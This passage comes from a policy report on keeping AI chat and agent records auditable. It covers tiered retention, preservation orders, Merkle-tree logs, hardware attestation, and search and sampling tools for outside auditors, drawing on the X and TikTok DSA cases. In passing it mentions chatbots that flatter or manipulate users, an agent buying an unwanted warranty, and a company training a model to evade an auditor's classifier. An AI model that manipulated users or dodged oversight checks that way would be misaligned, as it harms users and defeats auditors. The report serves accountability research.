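Tools are more difficult because other companies run many of them. An investigator can replay the web pages stored in an agent's log, but only while the rerun follows the original path. If the shopping agent opens a different review page, the log won't have a copy, and the live page may have changed. A more practical test is to restore everything the agent had received before the disputed step, then run that step several hundred times. This shows how often the agent would order the warranty from that point, but not how often it would get there.

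GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve. It says that voluntary investigations into recent incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, produced useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. A preservation rule should cover the model, prompts, filters and tool versions in use at the time, along with the logs. Otherwise a company could keep complete logs of an incident and still make it impossible to test the cause.

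### A schedule with three periods

Keeping everything for years would expose many private conversations for the sake of a few investigations. A tiered schedule would reduce that exposure. For an everyday chatbot, a reasonable schedule would keep all records for 90 days, a random sample for three years, and flagged events for five years. Ninety days would have covered the two months it took to notice the police tip, three years would allow comparisons across several model versions, and five years would match the EU code's rule for serious incidents.

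The table estimates storage for a service with a billion chats a day, at 5 kilobytes of text each. It assumes a 1% random sample and a filter that flags 0.2% of chats.

| Records | Kept for | Added each day | Stored at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 90 days | 5 terabytes | 450 terabytes |
| Random sample | 3 years | 0.05 terabytes | about 55 terabytes |
| Flagged or reported chats | 5 years | 0.01 terabytes | about 18 terabytes |

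The total is about 523 terabytes, which would cost around $10,500 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month. Keeping every chat for five years would take about 9,100 terabytes and cost roughly $183,000 a month. Backups and search indexes might raise these costs several times over, but they would still be small for a company with a billion chats a day. A company that cites storage costs as a reason not to keep chats should therefore have to show its calculations. Privacy is a stronger argument against keeping all chats for years.

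If a long agent run produces 5 megabytes of text, its transcript takes up as much space as 1,000 chats. A hundred million such runs a day would add 500 terabytes, and keeping them for 90 days would cost about $900,000 a month. If each run also saved 200 screenshots of half a megabyte, the cost would rise to around $19 million a month. Companies could save a lot by storing each web page once, however many agents read it, and by keeping screenshots only around purchases, deletions and other consequential actions.

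Organisations can already buy long retention of agent records. Anthropic lets them retrieve transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, its agent for office work, through a compliance service. For sessions run on users' own machines, it stores transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set its own limit. An employer can therefore have years of records about an agent's work, while a member of the public harmed by that work has no comparable right to them.

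The company should choose the random sample as chats take place, because a sample drawn on day 90 would miss chats that users had already deleted. If a user deletes a sampled chat, the company could remove the text but keep a short entry with the date, model version, broad subject and reason for removal. Reviewers would then know how many chats were missing and whether they were mostly about one subject.

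A 1% sample leaves out 99% of chats, so people need a way to move their own case into the five-year tier. The existing "report a problem" button could do this if pressing it stopped the deletion of the chat and its full log. The person would still have to notice the harm within 90 days. For high-risk decisions, such as hiring, the full record should last as long as the affected person can challenge the decision.

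### Orders that stop deletion

No fixed schedule can anticipate every investigation, so regulators and courts also need preservation orders. The European Commission issued one to X in January 2026, after users of its chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real women and children. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents* reports that X had to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content.

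The Commission acted under the DSA, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. It did not have to prove a violation first. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* says the order was preventive and no investigation had begun. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This sequence is a good precedent for AI because evidence may be lost while officials are still deciding whether to open a case.

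Internal documents matter here as much as chats. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok as a possible risk. Logs could show what Grok produced, but only emails, test results and meeting notes could show whether anybody at X had foreseen the problem.

The order's weakness is its fixed end date, which could come before the investigation is over. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the investigation as undecided, when less than a month of the order's announced period was left. The Commission can extend an order, as it had already done once, but keeping the evidence then depends on officials remembering to extend it. An order should last until the investigation and any appeals are over, unless the regulator lifts it sooner.

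A preservation order also can't recover records that have already been deleted. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, an order on 8 January saves nothing from before 9 December, and a company with zero retention may have no conversations to save. American courts can issue similar orders, as one did for ChatGPT's logs in 2025, but those orders have the same limit. Each order should require the company to list what it had already deleted, so that investigators don't mistake the remaining records for a complete set.

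AI companies should keep all records for a short period, a random sample for longer, and reported or flagged events the longest. They should also keep the old models and prompts needed to rerun these records. Once they publish a retention period, they should not shorten it for records they already hold, and a preservation order should override every deletion schedule. The AI Act will require companies to keep six months of logs for high-risk systems, and the DSA already lets the Commission order the largest services to preserve documents. GovAI has proposed that lawmakers specify what developers must keep. The three periods, the rule against shortening them and the duty to keep old systems are inferences from the deleted ad archives and the companies' current terms.

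## How outsiders can detect altered or deleted records

A company that keeps its records for years can still change them, and outsiders who see only the company's copy have little to compare it with. Academics had a similar difficulty in 2021 with data that Facebook had supplied through Social Science One, a project that gave researchers access to platform data. King and Persily said when they announced the dataset that it summarised how people had viewed and shared 38 million links, in more than 10 trillion numbers. On 10 September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American part left out everyone without detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. The Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that Facebook told researchers that data from other countries did not appear to be affected.

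Researchers had worked with Facebook's data for about two years. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Those figures came from a transparency report released that August, according to Engadget, so the discovery depended on Facebook publishing a second set of numbers.

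The error was probably an accident, since it made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their study on the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Fake news fell from 10% of clicks in the dataset to 7%, but their main conclusion still held.

Cryptography can reveal whether a company has changed or deleted records since storing them. It could not have caught the error in Facebook's data, because the error was already there when Facebook released the data.

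### Hashes, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. Anyone who saved a record's hash can therefore check later whether the company's copy has changed.

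A hash chain protects many records with one hash. Suppose a log has eight records. The company hashes record 1, then hashes record 2 together with that result, and continues until the last hash depends on all eight records. If someone edits record 3, every hash from the third on changes, so an outsider who saved only the last hash can detect the edit.

Outsiders need their own copy of the hashes, because a company that holds the records and the only copy of the hashes can edit a record and recalculate the hashes to match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. CloudTrail's integrity checks require users to trust Amazon, so they don't help when Amazon is a party to the dispute.

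Chains are slow to check. To confirm that record 3 belongs to the chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later link, which could mean a billion steps in a large log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. In this diagram, A to H are the hashes of records 1 to 8, AB is the hash of A and B together, and so on up to a single hash called the root:

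```
                  ROOT
             /            \
         ABCD              EFGH
        /    \            /    \
      AB      CD        EF      GH
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

Suppose an auditor has saved the root, and the company now produces record 3. The company also sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The auditor then takes these steps:

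1. Hash record 3 to get C.
2. Hash C with D to get CD.
3. Hash AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Hash ABCD with EFGH, and compare the result with the saved root.

If they match, the auditor knows, without having seen the other seven records, that record 3 was in the log when the company calculated the root and has not changed since.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of eight records needs three hashes because eight is 2³. A log of a billion records, slightly less than 2³⁰, needs about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. *Right to History* (2026), which applies these logs to the actions of AI agents, cites an earlier design whose proofs were larger but still small, at 3 kilobytes for 80 million events.

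### Proving that a log has only grown

An auditor also needs to know that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. Suppose the auditor saved the root, ABCD, when the log had four records. The log now has eight, and the company sends EFGH. If hashing ABCD with EFGH gives the new root, the first four records are unchanged.

The proof is a little longer if the old log had six records, because its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The company sends ABCD, EF and GH. The auditor hashes ABCD with EF to reproduce the old root, then hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and hashes ABCD with EFGH to get the new root. If the company had altered record 2 in between, it could not supply hashes that produced both roots. By the formula in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, this proof never takes more than 31 hashes for a billion records.

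A company can still delete a record's text, but it can't hide the deletion. It has to keep the record's hash for the roots to match, so when an auditor asks for record 3, the company must either produce it or admit that it is gone.

### How website certificates are checked

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees in this way for more than a decade. Browsers use a website's certificate to check that an encryption key belongs to that site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and if one issues a bank's certificate to the wrong person, that person may be able to impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency makes such mistakes visible by putting certificates in public logs.

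Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* explains that anyone can submit a certificate to a log, though most come from certificate authorities. The log's operator returns a signed receipt, promising to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two receipts, so they reject certificates from an authority that avoids the logs. Independent watchers called monitors download the entries, recalculate the root, and compare it with the one the operator signed.

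These checks can detect a change to a single bit. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021), by the developer of one monitor, describes an alarm about a log of 65,569,149 certificates. One bit had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed the wrong root, so it could not repair the log and had to stop adding to it.

Somebody also has to read the entries. From February 2024 to August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for an internet address that Cloudflare uses. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders around the start of September 2025, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

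A dishonest operator might keep two versions of a log and show each to a different audience. Each version could pass every test described so far. People can catch this by comparing the signed roots they have received, because two different roots for the same number of records prove that something is wrong. In November 2020, *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2020) reported two signed roots that could not belong to the same log. Another observer's collection of that log's roots showed that the operator had signed a good root and a bad one within a second of each other. The operator traced the problem to a test machine it had mistakenly connected to the live system. Less than two weeks after the report, Chrome's team said it would retire the affected logs.

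Newer systems assign this comparison to witnesses instead of relying on volunteers. Witnesses are independent parties that sign a root only after checking that it extends every root they signed before. If users accept only roots that most witnesses have signed, an operator can't easily show one person a different version from everyone else's. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 witness devices, held by custodians around the world. A single team is behind all 15, so they are less independent than 15 witnesses from separate teams would be. *Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) finds a similar weakness in encrypted messaging apps, which rely on a few outside auditors to catch conflicting versions of their key directories.

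An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it is usually not a sign of fraud. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025 and attributes most to software design. Only one involved a security compromise, and deliberate tampering by an operator is not among the listed causes. In six cases, operators had signed receipts for certificates that they never added to their logs.

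### Publishing the root and keeping the chats private

An AI company can't make its activity logs public the way certificates are, but it can publish their root hash. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces methods that keep only a root hash in a trusted place back to 1991 work by Haber and Stornetta.

Every hour, the company could add its new records to the tree, sign the root together with the time and the number of records, and send the signed result to at least two outside bodies, such as a regulator and a university library. A year of hourly roots would take up about 280 kilobytes. The company would keep the hashes inside the tree. At a billion chats a day, these would take up about 64 gigabytes each day, a little over 1% of the 5 terabytes of daily text assumed in the storage estimate above.

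Users would need receipts, as certificate authorities do. In the warfarin case, the man's app would save a signed receipt with the record's number and hash. If his daughter took the receipt to court, the company would have to produce that record and the 30 or so hashes that connect it to the root deposited at the time. If an employee had added a warning to the answer after hearing about the hospital, the text would no longer match the hash in the receipt. The app should also fetch the proof automatically after the next deposit, because the receipt alone doesn't prove that the deposit included the record.

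The deposit would also let outsiders draw a sample that the company can't rig. Once the root is fixed, an outside body picks record numbers at random, and the company must produce those records with their proofs. If the company has altered or deleted 1% of its records, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is very unlikely to catch a single altered record, which is why the man's receipt matters.

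The company should add each correction to the tree as a new entry that refers to the original, so that the deposited roots also show roughly when it made the change.

The outside bodies would need little money. Many certificate logs hold more than two billion certificates, and one with a newer design costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to the publisher Feisty Duck. It is harder to guarantee that the bodies will keep their records permanently. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) gave about six months' notice that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would shut down its older logs. A court may need an AI company's roots ten years later, so the bodies that hold them should be ones that expect to last.

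### Erasing a conversation but keeping its hash

If a user asks the company to erase a conversation, it can delete the text of record 3 and keep hash C. Proofs for the other records still work because they use C, not the text.

It is legally uncertain whether deleting a record's text but keeping its hash counts as erasure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and personal data means any information about an identifiable person. A hash can still reveal such information. Anyone who already has the text can hash it and confirm the match, and a snooper can guess short records. If a record contains only a "yes" or "no" for whether a particular person takes warfarin, the snooper can hash both answers and see which one matches. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), a study of audit records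 for AI, warns that hashing does not keep such fields confidential.

The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and to destroy the number along with the text. Nobody can then check a guess at the deleted text against the hash, which makes it much easier to argue that the hash is anonymous. A data protection authority might still object if the company kept an account name beside the hash, or if the random number remained in a backup. The GDPR has exceptions, including one for legal claims, but a company probably could not rely on that one for every chat. Lawmakers could settle the question by specifying whether, and for how long, a company may keep such a hash.

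A company might also delete a damaging record and claim that the user had asked it to. It should log a deletion note for every erased chat, as it would for sampled ones, and let auditors see the user's request.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the company committed to it, but not that the record was true or that the company recorded everything. If Facebook had deposited a hash of its Social Science One data, the faulty file would have passed every check for two years. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget some of the necessary checks and assume a log is already verified. The table shows which kinds of misconduct the deposited roots would expose.

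| What the company does | Do the roots expose it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or deletes a record after the deposit | Yes, once somebody asks for that record | Receipts and random requests |
| Edits a record before the deposit | No | A receipt issued with the answer |
| Never records an answer | No | Planted test queries |
| Records something false | No | Evidence from elsewhere, such as a card statement |
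| Gives different roots to different people | Only if they compare them | Witnesses |
| Names the wrong model version | No | Hardware that attests which model ran |

False records are a practical problem. Some of OpenAI's transcripts from 2026 contain falsified entries, and hashing them would only have preserved the falsehoods.

Unrecorded answers are the hardest to deal with. Certificate Transparency handles omissions well because browsers reject certificates without receipts, and browser makers are mostly independent of the certificate authorities. A chatbot's app could also reject answers without receipts, but the company that runs the chatbot usually writes the app too. This kind of check would work better for AI agents, because they deal with outsiders. A bank or an online shop could refuse an agent's order if it came without proof of being logged. In the dehumidifier case, the company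 could not then have lost the record of the €189 warranty unnoticed, though the check would not have prevented the warranty itself.

### What verifiable AI logs cost

Beshane's prototype gives an idea of how long making and checking these records takes. It applies a simple rule to each request to an AI system, stores the decision and returns a signed receipt. On a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, this typically took 16 milliseconds when the prototype waited for the disk to store the record safely, and 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't. Building a tree over 100,000 records and signing the root took about a tenth of a second, and checking one proof took four millionths of a second.

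Saving records safely to disk therefore causes most of the slowdown, and the tree adds almost none. A user would not notice a 16-millisecond delay, but waiting for the disk cut the prototype's capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. A billion chats a day is an average of 11,600 a second, which would take about 48 such logs running side by side, and more at busy times. A company could save records to disk in batches, but it would then have to delay receipts until the batch was saved or issue receipts with a weaker guarantee. Beshane tested a single machine, and acknowledges that the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce the performance claimed for it.

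Other designs focus on depositing proof outside the company. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes small, fixed-size evidence records that a company can link to an external log. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain so that the operator doesn't control the proof. A few institutions that publish the roots they receive would probably work as well as a blockchain, and courts would find them easier to understand.

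### Hardware that attests which model ran

Outsiders can't use a log's hashes to confirm that the model version recorded for an answer actually produced it. Some processors can help because they contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes software when it starts there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can then compare that hash with the approved version's.

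*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes combining attestation with a log modelled on Certificate Transparency. Anyone with the resulting record and the approved hashes could check that the funding agency had loaded the approved model, prompt and scoring guide, that the system had assessed the file the applicant submitted, and that the output had not changed. The agency would not have to reveal the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies attestation to safety tests, so that the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving it was the one that had passed the tests.

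Speed used to be a serious objection. The *Attestable Audits* prototype was slow, and the paper estimated that even a production version on suitable chips might have an overhead of about five times. More recent measurements of ordinary use are far lower. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. Protection slowed the output of well-configured models by about 1–3%. Poor configurations lost 30–40%, and training on eight chips lost 10–13%. Both researchers work at a company called Confidential.ai, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also cites low figures for running models, under 7% for a small model and nearly zero for a larger one.

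Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation itself takes. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.2 seconds on a pre-production system. That is too slow to repeat for every chat, but the delay hardly matters if the company runs attestation only when a machine starts and whenever an auditor asks.

Scale is also less of an obstacle than it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identified the lack of support for multiple chips as the central limitation, but Asad and Grunseid used eight together. They did not measure work spread across several machines, which the largest models may need.

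The greater weakness is physical access. Manufacturers designed this protection mainly for customers who rent machines from a cloud provider. According to the survey, those customers must still trust the provider to guard the hardware against physical attack. An AI company with its own data centre would itself be guarding the hardware meant to check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and that replacing broken cryptography may mean replacing the chip. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an independent cloud provider runs the machines. Even then, it covers only the machines that take part, and a company could use other machines to answer some users.

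AI companies should deposit a signed log root and a record count with at least two independent bodies every hour, give users receipts, and log every correction and erasure as a new entry. The AI Act's logging duty does not require tamper-evident logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes anchoring agents' records outside the operator's control, and the grant evaluation paper proposes public-style logs with attestation. The recommendations for hourly deposits, receipts for ordinary users and random requests are inferences from Certificate Transparency. Hardware attestation is worth requiring first where people are likely to dispute which model version was used, such as in hiring or after a serious incident.

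## Search tools, APIs and bulk downloads

Complete and unaltered records are of little use if outsiders can't find the ones they need. Search tools, APIs and bulk downloads are three common ways to read an archive, and each suits different questions.

A web search page suits people who have one question and don't write software. The warfarin patient's daughter could look up his conversation, and a journalist could read twenty answers about blood thinners. An API suits questions that researchers ask repeatedly, such as whether each new model version gives more dangerous answers than the last. A bulk download gives researchers the whole archive, or a random sample, to analyse on their own machines. They need this to calculate rates, because a search returns only matching records. They also need it to look for behaviour that nobody has built a filter for.

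### What was wrong with X's ad repository

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Faults in its ad repository accounted for €35 million, obstacles to researchers for €40 million, and misleading blue checkmarks for €45 million. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes the repository's faults in detail.

Users of the search tool had to choose one EU country, one advertiser's account and a range of dates. They could not search by an ad's content or topic, who paid for it, or the audience it targeted, so an investigator trying to find a scam already had to know which account was running it.

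Every search also took at least 200 seconds. The user's browser sent a request every two seconds to check whether the report was ready, and X delivered it only after exactly 100 requests, even if it was empty. When Commission staff sent the requests faster, they got reports in 15 seconds. X denied slowing the tool deliberately and blamed technical constraints, but this is hard to believe because the faster reports contained no errors. Requesting reports on 200 advertisers in all 27 EU countries, one at a time, would take 300 hours at 200 seconds each and less than a day at 15 seconds.

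The reports left out who had paid for each ad and linked to a post instead of including the ad's content. The advertiser could edit or delete that post, and X's terms banned scraping, the automated copying of web pages.

Results could change from one month to the next. On 7 May 2024, a search for one large advertiser's ads in Germany returned more than 260. On 13 June, a search covering the same period returned none, although some of the ads were less than a year old. A researcher in Paris looked for 250 random ads that French users had seen over several months and found only 58%. The researcher attributed most of the missing ads to suspended or deleted accounts, which are often the accounts that fraud investigators most want to examine. Mozilla had found every ad in its X sample, but it searched the day after it saw each one.

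Influencers' paid posts were in a separate 13-gigabyte file of at least 161 million entries. Each entry seemed to appear at least 57 times, so there were probably only about 2.8 million different ones. The repetition made the file too big for ordinary software to open.

The API returned an error message, even to testers who paid $100 a month for a subscription. X replied that it had fixed a bug in July 2024, but the Commission still could not use the API in February 2025. X also pointed out that independent auditors had approved its repository, but those auditors had also failed to get the API to work. A favourable audit is therefore a poor substitute for letting outsiders test the tool.

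Researchers who wanted data about ordinary posts had little more success. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. Successful applicants could normally collect a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had allowed.

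### More than three years to repair a search tool

Fabbri observes that outsiders could in principle have reproduced most of the Commission's evidence, because it came largely from simple tests. The case was still slow:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2023 | X's duties under the DSA begin |
| 18 December 2023 | The Commission opens formal proceedings |
| 12 July 2024 | The Commission issues preliminary findings against X |
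| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X |
| 15 June 2026 | A board of national regulators calls X's repair plan insufficient |
| 15 July 2026 | The Commission accepts the plan, after clarifying several points |
| 24 September 2026 | The US Justice Department says it has applied to support X in court |
| Mid-January 2027 | X's deadline to carry out the plan, with an independent audit to follow |

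X has promised better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and a working API, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). But Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs* that X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision.

Even if X meets its deadline, the repair will come more than 40 months after the duty began. By then, ads from the June 2024 European elections will be well past the DSA's one-year minimum, so the improved tool need not include them. An AI archive repaired that late would have the same problem, because the schedule proposed above would keep its random sample for only three years. Regulators should therefore test an AI archive's search tools before the legal duty begins.

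TikTok's case ended without a fine. The Commission opened proceedings in February 2024, and on 15 May 2025 it preliminarily found that the public could not search TikTok's ad repository comprehensively by key criteria (Lacourt (2025), in *European Commission preliminarily findings*). On the day it fined X, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok. TikTok agreed to show each ad in full, including its links, update the repository within 24 hours, and add targeting data and search filters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*.

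RTTNews' *EU secures TikTok's commitments on ad transparency as per DSA* reports that TikTok had up to 12 months to implement its commitments, depending on the commitment, so the last deadlines fall around December 2026. The commitments bind TikTok for five years (MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026)). Negotiation was faster than the X case, but it still allowed almost three years to pass between the opening of proceedings and the final fixes.

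### An API that leaves records out

TikTok also has a Research API, through which approved researchers can request data about public posts. In *TikTok's Research API*, Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) tested it with a list of about 260,000 posts from users who had donated their data. The API returned nothing for 70,239 of them, without explanation. The team had to scrape TikTok's website to learn that about 36% of the missing posts were deleted or private and that nearly all the others were public.

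Part of the problem was that the API sometimes dropped public posts from a batch if the batch also included a post that was no longer public. Researchers could request up to 100 posts per batch. They recovered about 12,400 posts by using new batches and individual requests, but roughly one in eight of the original 260,000 posts remained unavailable even though they were public.

Some of these posts were ads, and some came from Canada, which TikTok's documentation excludes. The team could not explain many of the others. One video missing from the API, a statement by TikTok's chief executive about a possible US ban, had more than 30 million views.

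Checking was slow because TikTok allowed only 1,000 requests a day. Retrying the last 32,000 posts one at a time, each on two different days, would have taken 64 days.

Researchers who don't know about such gaps can easily misread the missing data. For *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024), researchers expected more than a million videos and received 577,517. Because TikTok's documentation said that private and deleted videos could cause a shortfall, the paper treated the missing share as an indication of how much content had become unavailable. If the API was already dropping public videos, that estimate was too high.

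Entrena-Serrano and colleagues knew of no record of changes to TikTok's API. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a new result reflects a change on TikTok or a change in the API. The team set up a public dashboard that requests the same ten missing videos every day. This check takes little effort and would work equally well for an AI archive.

These problems are common across the industry. NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, rated 15 platforms in Brazil, the EU and the UK from 0 to 100. Ten scored 60 or less in every region for access to users' posts. Seven of the 14 platforms with ads failed to meet basic standards for ad data. The EU ad tools of X and Snapchat returned no results for any search NetLab tried, and users could search Google's only by advertiser.

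Many APIs lacked filters for place or language, so researchers studying one country had to download far more data than they needed and sort it themselves. This is hardest for groups with little money. Bluesky and YouTube scored above 80 for posts, so better access is technically possible. Legal pressure seems to matter too, since TikTok offered ad data for the EU and the UK but none for Brazil.

### Tests for an AI archive

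Each of these failures suggests a requirement for AI archives that outsiders could test.

| Requirement | Failure it responds to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for date, model version, product, country and harm category | X required a named advertiser; many APIs had no place or language filter | Use each filter alone, then in combination |
| Stable identifiers | X linked to posts that advertisers could edit or delete | Save 100 identifiers and look them up six months later |
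| Public change log | Researchers knew of no record of changes to TikTok's API | Repeat ten requests daily and compare any differences with the log |
| Random-sample export | X released ads one advertiser at a time | Compare the sample's dates, countries and versions with published totals |
| Documented rate limits | TikTok did not publish the limits for its ad API | Send requests up to the stated limit |
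| Reproducible results | A search on X returned 260 ads in May and none in June | Rerun a saved search and account for every difference |
| Specific error messages | TikTok's API did not distinguish deleted posts from withheld ones | Request deleted, restricted and invented identifiers |

The harm category is the least reliable search filter because somebody has to assign it. If the company's safety filter assigns it, searches by category will miss anything the safety filter missed. Users should be able to search without the category, and each category label should show which version of the safety filter assigned it.

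Rate limits should depend on the studies an archive is meant to support. With 1,000 requests a day and 100 records per request, a researcher could collect the 300,000 records needed to look for a one-in-100,000 behaviour in three days. Collecting the 10 million needed to measure its rate would take 100 days. A bulk export would avoid this wait.

Search results can be reproducible even though records expire and users delete chats. The archive should show the search date and the number of matches with each set of results, and list any matching records it has removed since.

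The deposited hashes described above can't show whether a search tool returned every record it should have. To check the tool, outsiders could pick 300 record numbers at random, note each record's date, version and country, and see whether searches for those details return the record. If all 300 appear, the tool probably finds at least 99% of records.

### Searching for behaviour instead of words

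Keyword search works for topics but not for most kinds of bad behaviour. A search for "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" would find answers about the combination without showing which ones were wrong. Flattery is harder to find because it has no distinctive words. "Great idea" may be honest praise, and a chatbot can flatter someone by dropping a sound objection. Manipulation may become clear only over dozens of messages.

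Auditors therefore need classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely each conversation is to contain a certain behaviour and flag those that score above a threshold. Precision and recall describe a classifier's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contain the behaviour, and recall is the share of conversations containing the behaviour that the classifier flags.

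Suppose auditors run a classifier over 10 million chats, of which 1,000 contain manipulation. The classifier flags 90% of the manipulative chats and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not manipulative | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

Recall is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900 ÷ 100,890, or about 0.9%. The classifier labels 99% of ordinary chats correctly, but there are so many ordinary chats that more than 99% of flags are false. A newspaper that reported every flag as a case of manipulation would overstate the number of cases about a hundredfold.

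Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly flags 0.01% of ordinary chats and catches 60% of the manipulative ones. It would flag 600 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so precision would rise to about 38%. The strict setting is better for finding examples to read, while the looser one is better for finding as many cases as possible, provided people can check the flags.

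Auditors can measure precision by reading a random sample of the flagged chats. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged chats. With the looser setting, only about one unflagged chat in 99,000 is manipulative. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged chats for a 95% chance of finding even one manipulative chat, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute per chat.

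Reviewers could save time by reading more of the chats that scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling. They could also plant chats that contain manipulation, although invented examples may be easier to detect than real ones. Neither method reliably finds kinds of manipulation that the classifier scores as harmless, so an audit should report recall as a range.

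The computing cost of classifying a sample of chats is manageable. In the storage estimate above, a 1% sample of one day's chats would contain 10 million chats. At 5 kilobytes each, they contain about 12.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, classifying the sample would cost $1,250, and classifying all of that day's billion chats would cost $125,000.

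### Who should control the classifier

An independent auditor should control the classifier, because anyone who sets the threshold can change the results without changing the chatbot. In the example, switching from the looser setting to the strict one cuts flags from 100,890 to about 1,600. A company that made that switch when it released a new model could announce a 98% fall in flagged manipulation, even if the new model was just as manipulative.

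The auditor should define the behaviour, choose the test examples and fix the threshold before seeing any results. Depositing a hash of the classifier would let others confirm that nobody changed it later. The auditor should run the same classifier on the old and new models and report its precision and recall separately for each language. The company should not see the test examples in advance, because it could train a model to avoid only the wording that the classifier detects. Meta's staff did something similar when they cleaned up the searches that Japanese regulators were running.

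Companies can reasonably object to letting auditors copy millions of private chats. The classifier could instead run where the chats are stored and release only totals, with a small sample for reviewers to read under supervision. TikTok has a similar arrangement for researchers outside universities, who run their analysis in an environment TikTok provides. But Entrena-Serrano and colleagues point out that TikTok can monitor all the research done there, and its employees check larger queries before releasing the results. In an AI audit, this would show the company what the auditor was looking for, so an independent body should operate the environment.

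A company's own classifiers are still useful, since its staff know the product and may look for problems outsiders wouldn't think of. Auditors could also apply the two-list method to both sets of confirmed cases, although classifiers built on similar language models would tend to miss the same cases.

An AI archive should have a search page, an API and a random-sample export that pass the tests in the table, and it should let independent auditors run their own classifiers. The DSA already requires a reliable tool with an API and searches by several criteria, but only for ads on the largest platforms and search engines. The recommendation to extend that duty to AI outputs, add the other tests and let auditors run their own classifiers is an inference from the failures at X and TikTok and the difficulty of finding behaviour by keyword.

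## Who gets access and on what terms

A search tool helps only the people allowed to use it. Social media companies have mostly chosen those people themselves, through eligibility rules, contracts, prices, conditions on publication and account bans.

### How platforms restricted outside research

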